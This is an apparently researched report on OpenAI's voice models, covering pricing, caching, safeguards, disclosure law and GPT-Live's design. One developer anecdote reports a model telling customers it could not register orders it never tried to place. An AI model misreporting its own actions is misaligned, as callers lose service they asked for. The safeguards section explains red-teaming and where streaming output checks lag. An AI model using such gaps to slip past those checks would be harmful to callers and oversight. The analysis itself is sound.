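| Images | $5.00 | $0.50 | Not available |

The cached rate applies to repeated parts of the conversation. GPT-Realtime-Translate costs $0.034 per minute of audio and GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs $0.017.

GPT-Realtime-2 costs the same as gpt-realtime for audio, images and text input, but its text output costs $24 per million tokens, up 50% from $16. Reports at launch that called the price unchanged missed this increase. It matters most when the model reasons at length, because reasoning tokens presumably count as text output, as OpenAI lists no separate price for them.

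The API counts 600 tokens per minute of caller audio and 1,200 per minute of agent audio, which comes to 1.92 cents a minute for listening and 7.68 cents a minute for speaking. Cutting one minute from the agent's answers therefore saves the cost of four minutes of listening. Silence is usually free, because voice activity detection filters it out before it reaches the conversation. OpenAI doesn't charge for the connection or bandwidth either, though a phone company will charge for carrying the call.

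### A ten-minute support call

Suppose a caller and a voice agent have 20 exchanges, in each of which the caller speaks for 15 seconds and the agent answers for 15. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 text tokens. The agent also produces one text token for every three audio tokens, and it makes no tool calls. The new material in the call costs about 54 cents:

| New material | Tokens | Cost |
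|---|---|---|
| Caller's speech | 3,000 | $0.096 |
| Agent's speech | 6,000 | $0.384 |
| Agent's text | 2,000 | $0.048 |
| Instructions, first time | 2,000 | $0.008 |
| Total | 13,000 | $0.536 |

The model also receives the whole conversation again for each answer. One exchange contains 450 audio tokens, 150 from the caller and 300 from the agent. The second answer therefore requires 450 old audio tokens as input, the third requires 900 and the twentieth requires 8,550. Over the whole call, the repeated audio comes to:

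$$450 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 19) = 450 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 85{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

At the full rate, this would cost $2.74, about five times as much as everything new in the call. The repeated text and instructions would add 23 cents, bringing the whole call to $3.50.

Caching cuts the price of repeated audio to an eightieth and the price of repeated text to a tenth. If it worked for every repeated token, the 85,500 audio tokens would cost 3.4 cents and the whole call 59 cents. Caching is automatic, but OpenAI describes it as "best-effort and not guaranteed", so a real call will probably cost something between the two totals.

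OpenAI doesn't say how many reasoning tokens each level of effort typically uses, so the table uses 100 per answer for light reasoning and 1,000 for heavy reasoning. It also assumes that the service doesn't add reasoning tokens to the conversation history.

| Repeated tokens cached | No reasoning | 100 per answer | 1,000 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.59 | $0.64 | $1.07 |
| 80% | $1.17 | $1.22 | $1.65 |
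| Half | $2.05 | $2.09 | $2.53 |
| None | $3.50 | $3.55 | $3.98 |

Heavy reasoning adds 48 cents to the call, 16 cents of which comes from the higher price of text output. If caching fails completely, the call costs $2.91 more. A developer who wants to reduce costs should therefore check the caching before lowering the reasoning effort.

The cost in the top row may be slightly too low, because it includes the agent's answer at the cached rate even the first time that answer returns as input. If the service charges the full rate that first time, the cheapest call costs 78 cents.

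Without caching, a 20-minute call with the same rhythm would cost $12.92, almost four times as much as the ten-minute call. With full caching, it would cost $1.27, slightly more than double. Frequent short turns also raise the cost. If the ten-minute call contained 40 exchanges, the repeated audio would roughly double, even with the same total speaking time.

**Tool calls.** Each tool result requires another response, so the service charges again for the conversation so far. Halfway through this conversation, that would cost about 15 cents without caching and less than a third of a cent with it.

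**Transcripts.** OpenAI charges separately for a transcript of the caller's words. Transcribing five minutes of speech with GPT-Transcribe, at $0.0045 per minute, would cost about 2 cents.

### Keeping the cache intact

Caching works only where the new input matches earlier input, so after a change near the start of a conversation, the cache can't be used for anything that follows. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions come first, so if an application rewrites them halfway through a call, much of the history is billed at the full rate on the next turn.

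Dropping old messages causes the same problem. OpenAI suggests limiting the history to save money. Its example sets a limit of 8,000 tokens after the instructions and keeps 80% of that when the conversation exceeds it. In the support call, the service would first remove messages at the sixteenth exchange. The roughly 6,400 remaining tokens would no longer match the cache, and processing them at the full rate would cost about 17 cents. Keeping the old messages would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per turn.

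A limit therefore saves money mainly when caching already works badly or the conversation is much longer than this one. Replacing old messages with a summary also breaks the cache, so an application should do it occasionally rather than at every turn.

Developers can measure how well caching works with the `response.done` event, which lists the number of cached tokens for each response, divided into text, audio and images. In OpenAI's sample event, 64 of the 132 input tokens came from the cache, all of them text. OpenAI advises developers to run a sample session in the Playground with their own instructions and tools, then read the usage from its logs.

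### Translation and captions

For the models with prices per minute, a developer only needs to multiply the price by the number of sessions and their length.

| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translated call between two people, per minute | 2 sessions × $0.034 | $0.068 |
| The same call for ten minutes | 10 × $0.068 | $0.68 |
| One-hour talk translated into five languages | 5 sessions × 60 × $0.034 | $10.20 |
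| One hour of captions | 60 × $0.017 | $1.02 |

Both sessions of the translated call run throughout, so the company pays for two streams, including silence, even though usually only one person is speaking.

The price of the talk is based on a server opening one session per language. If 300 listeners each opened a session in their own browser, the same hour would cost $612.

Captions cost the same with GPT-Live-Transcribe. Transcribing the recording afterwards with GPT-Transcribe adds 27 cents an hour, for a total of $1.29.

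### OpenAI's newer voice models

OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows the same token prices for GPT-Realtime-2.1 as for its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-2. The support call would therefore cost the same if the new model spoke and reasoned for as long as the old one.

OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* lists the smaller version at $10 per million audio input tokens and $20 per million audio output tokens. Text output costs $2.40 per million, a tenth of the larger model's price. The support call would cost 19 cents with full caching and $1.05 without it. The discount for repeated audio is smaller than with the larger model, although cached tokens still cost less, at 30 cents per million instead of 40.

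OpenAI warns that its mini models tend to be worse at following instructions and using tools. It recommends developing an application with the larger model, then testing whether the mini model is good enough. With 80% caching, three calls to the mini model would cost $1.08, less than the $1.17 for one call to the larger model. But having to ring three times would probably frustrate callers, and a failed call that reaches a human employee will probably cost the company far more than either model.

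#### GPT-Live and its backend model

GPT-Live-1 passes difficult questions and tool use to a separate text model. The voice part costs $0.05 per minute, billed by the second, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The developer pays for the text model separately.

The voice for the ten-minute call would cost 50 cents. Suppose the agent also consults the backend model five times, sending 3,000 tokens and receiving 500 each time, with no caching. The cost of these consultations depends on which OpenAI text model the developer chooses. The price for Luna comes from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

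| Backend model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Backend cost | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.003 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.055 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $0.220 | $0.72 |

OpenAI points out that a more expensive backend model can reduce the total cost if it finishes the task sooner. In this example, Astra would have to shorten the call by more than three minutes to cost less than Sol. That is a lot to expect in a ten-minute call, so the better reason to use Astra is that it might solve a problem Sol can't. OpenAI recommends comparing the cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts.

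Waiting also costs money with GPT-Live. The active rate of $0.05 per minute applies while either side speaks, while both are silent and while the backend model works, even if the microphone is muted. OpenAI later introduced a standby rate of $0.02 per minute, which its current price list shows for both GPT-Live-1 and the newer GPT-Live-1.1. If a customer spent three of the ten minutes looking for a document and the session was on standby for those three minutes, the voice would cost 41 cents instead of 50.

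The lower rate applies only if the developer has configured standby, the session uses WebRTC, and the silence has lasted long enough to trigger the idle timeout. For a long task such as writing software, the application can close the session while the backend model works, then open a new one with the result.

OpenAI normally charges for 15 seconds of voice time, or 1.25 cents, to open a WebRTC session, and deducts that amount from the bill once the conversation starts. Opening a session whenever someone visits a page would cost $12.50 for every thousand visitors who never speak.

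### Comparing token and minute prices

Google also charges for audio by the token, but each of its tokens covers less sound. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio, while OpenAI counts 10 for the user's speech and 20 for the model's. Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate costs $3.50 per million input tokens, about a ninth of GPT-Realtime-2's price, but a minute of input costs 0.53 cents, more than a quarter of GPT-Realtime-2's 1.92 cents.

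Those two models do different jobs, so GPT-Realtime-Translate is the closer comparison. Google puts the full price of its model at about $0.0368 per minute, with $0.0053 for the original speech and $0.0315 for the translation. OpenAI's price of $0.034 is about 8% lower. Google also has a free tier, but it uses data from that tier to improve its products.

The available price for Gemini 4 Live, Google's new conversational model, is second-hand. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (Faisal, 2026) reports roughly $0.023 per minute of active audio, or 23 cents for ten minutes, the same as for the previous generation. It also cites a VentureBeat report that OpenAI's voice models cost three times as much. GPT-Live-1 costs only 2.2 times as much for the voice alone, so VentureBeat's figure may include a backend model.

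| Model | The ten-minute support call |
|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 or GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $0.59 to $3.50, depending on caching |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | $0.19 to $1.05, depending on caching |
| GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1.1 | $0.50 to $0.72, depending on the backend model |
| Gemini 4 Live | About $0.23, from the reported rate |

The ranges for the first two models exclude reasoning tokens. Under the earlier assumptions, those tokens would add at most 48 cents to the cost of the GPT-Realtime-2 call.

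The price ranking can change with the conversation. In this call, both sides talk constantly, which favours a price per minute. If six of the ten minutes were silent, GPT-Live's voice would still cost 50 cents at the active rate, while the charge for GPT-Realtime-2 would cover only the four minutes of speech. Long spoken answers from the agent raise the price of GPT-Realtime-2 but not the price of GPT-Live's voice.

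OpenAI charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026 when a customer requires it to process data in a particular region. Customers who buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock pay those companies instead.

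## Safeguards, disclosure and misuse

OpenAI monitors live sessions and can stop a conversation, but it leaves much of the work of preventing misuse to the companies that build voice agents. It has published safety test results for GPT-Live, its July 2026 voice model, but apparently none for the three May models.

### Who has to act

| Protection | Who must act | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
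| Classifiers that monitor sessions | OpenAI | A harmful conversation continues unless the developer's own checks stop it |
| Rules against spam, fraud and deception | The developer and its users | OpenAI can withdraw access |
| Telling people they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious | The developer | OpenAI can withdraw access, and the company may also break the law |
| A code that identifies each end user | The developer, if it chooses to | No penalty, but one user's abuse can put the whole company's access at risk |
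| Preset voices | OpenAI, which also approves custom voices | Someone could use the model to copy another person's voice |

In its May announcement, OpenAI said its classifiers can halt certain conversations that break its rules on harmful content. It gave no figures for how many harmful conversations they miss or how many harmless ones they stop. Wrongly stopping a conversation could be a particular problem for translation, because an interpreter at a police interview, for example, has to repeat threats and violent details. OpenAI doesn't say whether its classifiers allow for that.

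The user codes, which OpenAI calls safety identifiers, let OpenAI block one abusive person instead of the whole company. OpenAI recommends using a scrambled version of an internal user ID, so that it doesn't receive anyone's name. The application has to send the code again for each session. The codes work well in an app with accounts but less well on a phone line, where callers don't log in. For users without accounts, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID, but then ten calls from one person appear to come from ten different people.

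According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, a violation can lead OpenAI to delay a response while it runs more checks, or to block a user's identifier, which it currently can't unblock. If a company's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI warns the company and, if they continue, cuts off its access, usually after seven days. The guide was written for GPT-5 and focuses on biology and chemistry. It includes an example of a Realtime session, but it isn't clear how much of this procedure would apply to, for example, a voice agent that harasses people.

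#### Rules for developers

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November bans fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. It also bans using someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse listeners about whether it is authentic.

Some of the other rules affect ordinary businesses, which can't automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance, housing and medicine without human review. An insurer's voice agent could take down the details of a claim, for example, but a person should review a decision to refuse it. The policies also forbid inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that used live calls to score its employees' moods would break this rule. It is less clear whether a spoken tutor that detects a student's frustration would also break it, since OpenAI advertises GPT-Realtime-2's ability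 to respond to frustrated users.

The duty to disclose the use of AI is less clearly documented. It appears in the May announcement, and OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide attributes a similar duty to the usage policies, but the current policies do not explicitly require disclosure. Developers should still treat the duty as binding because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require them to follow the API's documentation. An agent that pretends to be a person would also probably break the ban on deceit.

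The service terms are more explicit about Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Customers must disclose that its speech is AI-generated, and they may not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin.

Before a real person's voice can be copied to make a custom voice, that person must record a set sentence giving consent. A second recording, of 30 seconds or less, provides the voice to copy. The voices in the two recordings must match, and OpenAI rejects a consent recording that doesn't follow the script. These checks make it harder to copy someone's voice from an old interview.

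### Checking speech before someone hears it

Developers usually check a voice agent's words as it speaks. A text application can check a whole answer before showing it, but doing the same in a voice agent would make the caller wait for the full answer before hearing any of it.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can run a developer's checks on the transcript of an agent's speech. By default, the checks run every 100 characters and again at the end, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* guide. In English, 100 characters are about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech. The model usually produces text faster than the speech plays, so a check can often stop a bad sentence before the caller hears it.

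The checks won't always be fast enough. "Yes, we'll refund you today" is only 27 characters long, and the caller may hear it before the first check has finished. A developer can run the checks more often, but each one takes time.

Checking the caller's words first is no easier, because the transcript may contain mistakes and may arrive after the model has started to answer. Waiting for it lengthens the pause before the model replies.

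A transcript also leaves out the agent's voice, so it doesn't show whether the agent sounded calm or threatening, or had started to imitate the caller. OpenAI addressed imitation in GPT-4o, an earlier speech model, with a classifier that compared the model's voice with the approved ones. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. The May announcement doesn't mention such a classifier for GPT-Realtime-2.

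Mistaken tool calls are a more serious problem, because cutting off the agent's speech doesn't reverse them. If a caller asks to pay $15 and the model requests a payment of $50, the money may be gone before any safeguard checks the agent's next sentence.

The Agents SDK can pause a tool until someone approves the request. In an app, the user can approve it on screen, but on a phone call the developer needs another method, such as an employee or a confirmation that the payment software requires. In a browser app, a tool's code runs in the user's browser by default, so OpenAI advises sending sensitive actions to the developer's server. OpenAI's sample refund tool passes the request and the conversation to a second agent on the server, which decides whether the refund is justified.

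### Safety tests for GPT-Live but not GPT-Realtime-2

In a system card, a company describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* concentrates on speech, but OpenAI appears not to have published a card for GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Realtime-Translate or GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The May announcement doesn't mention one. In late November, the front page of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site listed a card for GPT-Live-1.1 but none for the GPT-Realtime models. That page shows only the latest eight updates, so an older card could exist.

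Without a card, buyers have no published scores for how GPT-Realtime-2 handles harmful requests, scams or callers in distress. They also don't know whether its safeguards work equally well in every language. A card could also have covered translation and transcription errors that change the meaning of a medical or legal conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes two sets of tests. One used requests from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their audio, and the other used synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the ChatGPT feature it replaced. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are safer.

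| Subject | Real requests: AVM | Real requests: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

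GPT-Live-1 did much better on illicit behaviour in both sets. It improved on emotional reliance with synthetic speech but scored lower with real requests, although OpenAI says the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, so good results on synthetic speech may not carry over.

The comparison also favours the new model because OpenAI built the test from real requests, focusing on cases that AVM had handled badly. A different model could do better on those while making new mistakes elsewhere. The card doesn't give the number of requests. OpenAI also transcribed the real recordings before generating the responses, and the card doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live-1 received the original audio. If it received only text, the test couldn't show how it responds to a frightened or slurred voice.

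These scores can't replace tests of GPT-Realtime-2, which is a different model. They are incomplete even for developers who use GPT-Live-1. OpenAI tested it with one of its own text models doing the harder work, but in the API a developer can give that role to another company's model, which has different safety training. OpenAI didn't add safety results when it announced the API version in September.

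OpenAI also documents more safeguards for GPT-Live in ChatGPT than for GPT-Realtime-2. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's system can steer GPT-Live towards a safer answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on screen or end the conversation. For GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI describes only halting the conversation. If someone mentions suicide to a shop's voice agent, any gentler response depends largely on the model and the shop's instructions.

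### The SynthID watermark

SynthID is Google DeepMind's method for hiding a signal in AI-generated media. In audio, people can't hear the signal but software can detect it. OpenAI began using SynthID for images in May 2026 and extended it on 31 July to what OpenAI calls "supported audio" from ChatGPT and the API.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this includes GPT-Realtime-2. Its update to the GPT-Live announcement names only GPT-Live. The broader announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), doesn't list the supported models, and OpenAI warns on a help page that coverage varies by product, model and file type.

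A developer can upload a recording of GPT-Realtime-2 to OpenAI's public verification tool to check whether that recording has a watermark. If the tool finds none, the model may not be covered, or the clip may be too short or too heavily altered.

A watermark would do little to help someone who receives a suspicious call, because they would have to record the call and upload the file to the detection tool. Compression, noise or format conversion can also weaken the signal. The tool doesn't identify who made the audio, and it isn't designed to detect speech from other companies' models. It is more useful to a journalist who wants to check a leaked recording.

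### Fraud and deliberate attacks

During the 2024 presidential primary in New Hampshire, thousands of voters received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, suggesting that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). OpenAI's Realtime API didn't exist yet, so the case isn't evidence against these models. A live voice agent could be more convincing than a recorded message because it can answer a suspicious listener's questions.

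OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often people use its live models for fraud. According to its system card for GPT-Live, the company's monitoring lets it measure how common abuse is, but the card includes no results.

The same card describes red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They tested scams and manipulation, impersonation, identifying people by their voices, and altered audio, all without the surrounding safeguards so that they could examine the model's own training. OpenAI found that GPT-Live already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation, so it concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It calls its fixes "robust" but doesn't give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

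Noise, accents and interruptions made GPT-Realtime-1.5 fail more tasks in the *τ-Voice* study. The test included no attempts to trick the model, so the result does not measure how well it resists deliberate attacks.

Independent researchers who want to measure that face another obstacle, because OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing". Developers can test their own products, and OpenAI encourages them to include testers who try to persuade the agent to ignore its instructions.

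OpenAI's custom-voice tool needs no more than 30 seconds of speech to copy a voice, so companies such as banks shouldn't accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. A login or a code sent to a registered phone would be safer.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency rules for AI systems, has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page confirms. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but didn't change the substance of the transparency rules, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

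A system that talks directly with people must let them know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines call for this at the first interaction, and a spoken statement is enough in a voice call. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that calling the agent an "assistant" or putting a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. A clinic's agent could therefore open with "Hello, I'm an AI system that handles appointments". Callers can interrupt GPT-Realtime-2 by default, so the developer should prevent them from accidentally cutting off that sentence.

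It is less clear how this duty applies to GPT-Realtime-Translate, because the listener is talking with another person rather than with an AI. Telling both people that software is translating would be a simple precaution.

The European Commission approved a draft of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, but the guidelines become applicable only after formal adoption in every official language. Companies have to comply with the law itself, Article 50, whether or not the guidelines have been adopted.

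Article 50 also requires generative systems to mark their output as artificial. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. GPT-Realtime-2 came out in May, so it qualified for this extension, which has now expired. OpenAI's silence about the watermark is therefore a practical problem for its European customers. The company describes its markers as a way for developers to meet "their own transparency obligations", which suggests it expects them to share the responsibility.

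Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

### US rules on artificial voices in calls

US federal law bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed to them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also restricts calls that use AI-generated voices. A clinic whose voice agent phones patients should therefore get their consent first. The robocall rule doesn't stop the agent from answering when a patient phones the clinic.

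In autumn 2026 the FCC considered a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial or recorded voices without prior consent. The group argued that this would help them reach voters in more languages and improve polling. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of misinformation and imitations of well-known voices. Schenck (2026) reported in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition* that one FCC commissioner predicted "a tsunami of robocalls".

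The request was open for public comment in early October, and Swenson reported that the FCC could decide as soon as late October. Even with a waiver, some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, and campaigns that used GPT-Realtime-2 for such calls would break OpenAI's ban on political campaigning.

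## July to December 2026: GPT-Realtime-2.1, GPT-Live and rival voice models

GPT-Realtime-2 was OpenAI's newest voice model for two months. Its update, GPT-Realtime-2.1, came out on 6 July 2026 and works in much the same way. GPT-Live followed in ChatGPT on 8 July. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder tasks to a separate text model.

### GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its mini version

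According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-Realtime-2.1 recognises letters and digits better and handles silence, noise and caller interruptions better. Neither the changelog nor the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, *New Realtime models on the API*, gives scores for these improvements. One developer who replied to the announcement saw no major difference between the new model and GPT-Realtime-2.

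OpenAI also announced that it had cut the 95th-percentile delay, or p95, by at least 25%. If a service gives 1,000 answers, the p95 is the delay that only the slowest 50 exceed. Cutting it from four seconds to three, for example, would shorten the longest waits even if a typical answer was no faster. The improvement came from better caching and applied to all the Realtime voice models, so companies that stayed with GPT-Realtime-2 should have benefited too.

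In Artificial Analysis' measurements, GPT-Realtime-2's average delay at high reasoning effort halved between June and November. Caching probably isn't the reason, because the test uses separate questions, which leave little earlier conversation to cache, and the delay at minimal effort hardly changed.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini is a distilled model, meaning OpenAI trained it on a larger model's output. It can reason before it answers, and its context window of 128,000 tokens is four times the size of gpt-realtime-mini's. OpenAI says it recognises letters and digits better than GPT-Realtime-2, although its audio costs less than a third as much.

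Developers who tried to move from gpt-realtime-mini had mixed results. One changed only the model, keeping the same instructions, tools and phone connection. The new model followed rules more consistently and understood Portuguese names better, but it stopped calling the tool that placed orders. It would collect and confirm a customer's order, then say it couldn't register the order.

Another team spent a couple of weeks switching a sales-call agent to the new model. The agent began to narrate its script with lines such as "Let's move on to the next question", despite repeated instructions not to. It also took examples too literally. If it was supposed to continue when the customer agreed, with "Yes" given as an example, it could match the example instead of the meaning and skip a step. The calls became stable again when the team went back to the old model, which OpenAI will shut down in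 January 2027.

A few complaints don't show how common these faults are, but the faults resemble known traits of GPT-Realtime-2, which follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and speaks preambles by default. Some of the faults may therefore affect the whole new generation, so a company could encounter them with the full-size model too.

### One request through GPT-Live

GPT-Live's voice model receives and produces audio continuously and determines when to speak, so it does not need the separate turn detector that earlier voice models relied on. When a question needs a web search, longer reasoning or outside software, the voice model passes it to a backend model. DeepLearning.AI titled its article on this design *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

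In ChatGPT, paying subscribers got GPT-Live-1 and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. GPT-5.5 was the backend model at launch. Developers got access on 10 September, when OpenAI added GPT-Live-1 to its API with its own endpoint, `/v1/live/sessions`.

Suppose a patient phones a clinic and asks, "Can you move my appointment to, um... Thursday, and will my insurance still cover it?" Uberti and Malkani explain how the system in ChatGPT handles such a request, and the API version rests on the same architecture:

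1. When the call begins, the server starts a session with the backend model and has it process the opening context. The first hard question then doesn't have to wait for this work.
2. The patient's voice streams into the voice model, which can wait through the "um".
3. The voice model delegates the question, since the answer is in the clinic's records. Meanwhile it can say that it is checking and keep talking with the patient.
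4. The backend model reasons, looks up the calendar and the insurance record with tool calls, and produces an answer. All this takes place on a separate path from the sound, so a slow calendar delays the answer but doesn't make the voice stutter.
5. The answer goes back to the voice model, which works it into the conversation.

The patient might add "mornings are better" during step 4. The voice model can respond at once, but the backend model may already be searching for afternoon appointments. GPT-6 Astra, one of the text models a developer can use, accepts extra instructions while it works, so an application could pass on the change. With a backend model that lacks this feature, the application might have to restart the search.

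Developers can delegate in two ways. With Responses delegation, the backend is one of OpenAI's text models. With client delegation, developers connect their own backend, which can be another company's model or a complete agent. OpenAI's sample code passes spoken questions about a software project to its coding agent, Codex. Codex may read the files but not change them, and it is instructed to answer in two short spoken sentences. The application returns the answer in a `session.commentary.append` event, with an ID that links it to the question.

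#### Keeping the sound moving

Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that conversation can cover a short wait but can't hide a very slow backend model. They shortened the wait by adjusting the backend model's reasoning effort, output length and number of round trips to its tools.

Sessions also start faster. An ordinary WebRTC connection needs six network round trips before sound and data can flow, while OpenAI's revised version needs one. If each round trip takes 100 ms, that saves half a second. OpenAI also rewrote the software that carries the audio. By its measure of smooth delivery, only 5% of audio frames now exceed the delay that half used to exceed.

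A long call eventually outgrows the model's context window. OpenAI shortens the history in the background while one copy of the model keeps talking, then loads the shortened version into a second copy and switches the call over when that copy is ready. The caller shouldn't notice the switch, but the model may lose details that the shortened history leaves out.

Continuous speech also makes it harder to keep a transcript. ChatGPT's screen and parts of its safety system still need separate messages, so the server has to use partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking. A murmured "okay" from the model usually shouldn't become a message, but a real interruption often should. The server keeps a provisional transcript for the screen and a final one for records.

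Before the launch, OpenAI sent a small but growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both the old system and the new one, while users heard only the old one. One supporting component reached its limit sooner than OpenAI had expected from its load tests, and requests had to wait. Long sessions and reconnections also revealed faults that had rarely appeared in short tests.

### Reasoning inside or outside the voice model

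If GPT-Realtime-2 handled the clinic call instead, a detector would first have to decide whether the silence after "um" was the end of the turn. The voice model itself would then reason about the request, make the tool calls and speak the answer. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* describes this as one end-to-end process, from incoming sound through reasoning to speech.

| | GPT-Realtime-2 and 2.1 | GPT-Live-1 |
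|---|---|---|
| What determines when the agent speaks | Turn detection, or a command from the application | The voice model |
| Where the harder reasoning happens | In the voice model | In the backend model |
| What the reasoning model works from | The caller's speech | Text |
| How to get better reasoning | Raise the effort, or wait for a new voice model | Choose another backend model |
| Images | Accepted | Only through another model |
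| Billing | By the token | By the minute, plus the backend model |

The biggest advantage of GPT-Live's design is that its reasoning can improve without a new voice model. After GPT-5, OpenAI took nine months to release a voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and developers could use it behind GPT-Live-1 a week later. Developers can also choose a backend model to suit the task. OpenAI suggests its small model Luna for scheduling and order updates, and Astra for complicated customer problems.

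The tradeoff is that the reasoning model no longer receives the caller's voice. If the patient sounds doubtful about Thursday, GPT-Live-1 can respond to the doubt when it speaks, but a text model behind it receives only words, as in a cascade. A developer could have the application add a note such as "the caller seems unsure". GPT-Realtime-2 can use both the words and the tone when it reasons.

Delegation also adds points of failure. The voice model may not pass on a question that it should, or the backend model may answer a request that the caller has since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page doesn't list images or video among the model's inputs, so an agent that has to examine a photo of a broken router needs a separate vision model.

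For an existing customer, the work of changing designs may matter more than any of this. GPT-Live-1 uses a different address from the Realtime API and needs a backend as well as instructions for the voice. OpenAI has made the move easier by letting GPT-Live-1 supply transcripts and mark the ends of turns, so software built around turns can still work. GPT-Live-1 also accepts keyword hints, which GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't.

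The move may simplify the system of a company that already runs a cascade. Tony Stoyanov, whose company builds agents that talk with patients, said GPT-Live-1 let the company remove 23,000 lines of code, making its code base 80% simpler.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

When GPT-Live came out in July, OpenAI compared it with Advanced Voice Mode. People held matched five- to ten-minute conversations with the old and new models and strongly preferred both versions of GPT-Live. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and said which model they liked better overall.

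GPT-Live-1 also did much better on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 Instant as the backend model for the fastest setting and GPT-5.5 Thinking for the two slower ones, so the tests largely compare GPT-5.5 with an older voice model.

For the API release, OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Realtime-2.1 and other voice models. It names a backend model for some of the tests:

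| What the test covers | What counts | Backend model named |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and murmurs such as "mm-hmm" | Behaviour at each moment | None |
| Background speech, remarks to someone else, murmurs and interruptions | How the model reacts | None |
| The end of the user's turn | Time until the reply starts | None |
| Spoken requests with hesitations and corrections | The right series of tool calls | Terra, low effort |
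| The same kind of request | An answer that matches what the user meant | Terra, low effort |
| Customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company | Tasks completed at the first attempt | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort |
| Bank support, 97 tasks | Tasks completed at the first attempt | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort |

GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of conversational behaviour. OpenAI says there were large gains both in reply speed and in how the model interacted. The voice model itself controls both, so the choice of backend should make little difference.

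GPT-Live-1's advantage was expected, because the test rewards skills that full-duplex models are designed to have. The size of the advantage is still informative. GPT-Realtime-2 had led Artificial Analysis' turn-taking measure in May with more than 95%, which left almost no room for improvement, yet this test found a wide gap between its successor and GPT-Live-1. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the usual turn-taking tests match people's judgment poorly, which is a reason to treat both numbers with caution.

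GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3's customer-service tasks when GPT-6 Astra did the reasoning. The tasks cover the same three businesses as τ-Voice, but OpenAI's headline score gives each business equal weight. If Tau3 has as few airline tasks as τ-Voice, each airline task counts more than twice as much as a shop task.

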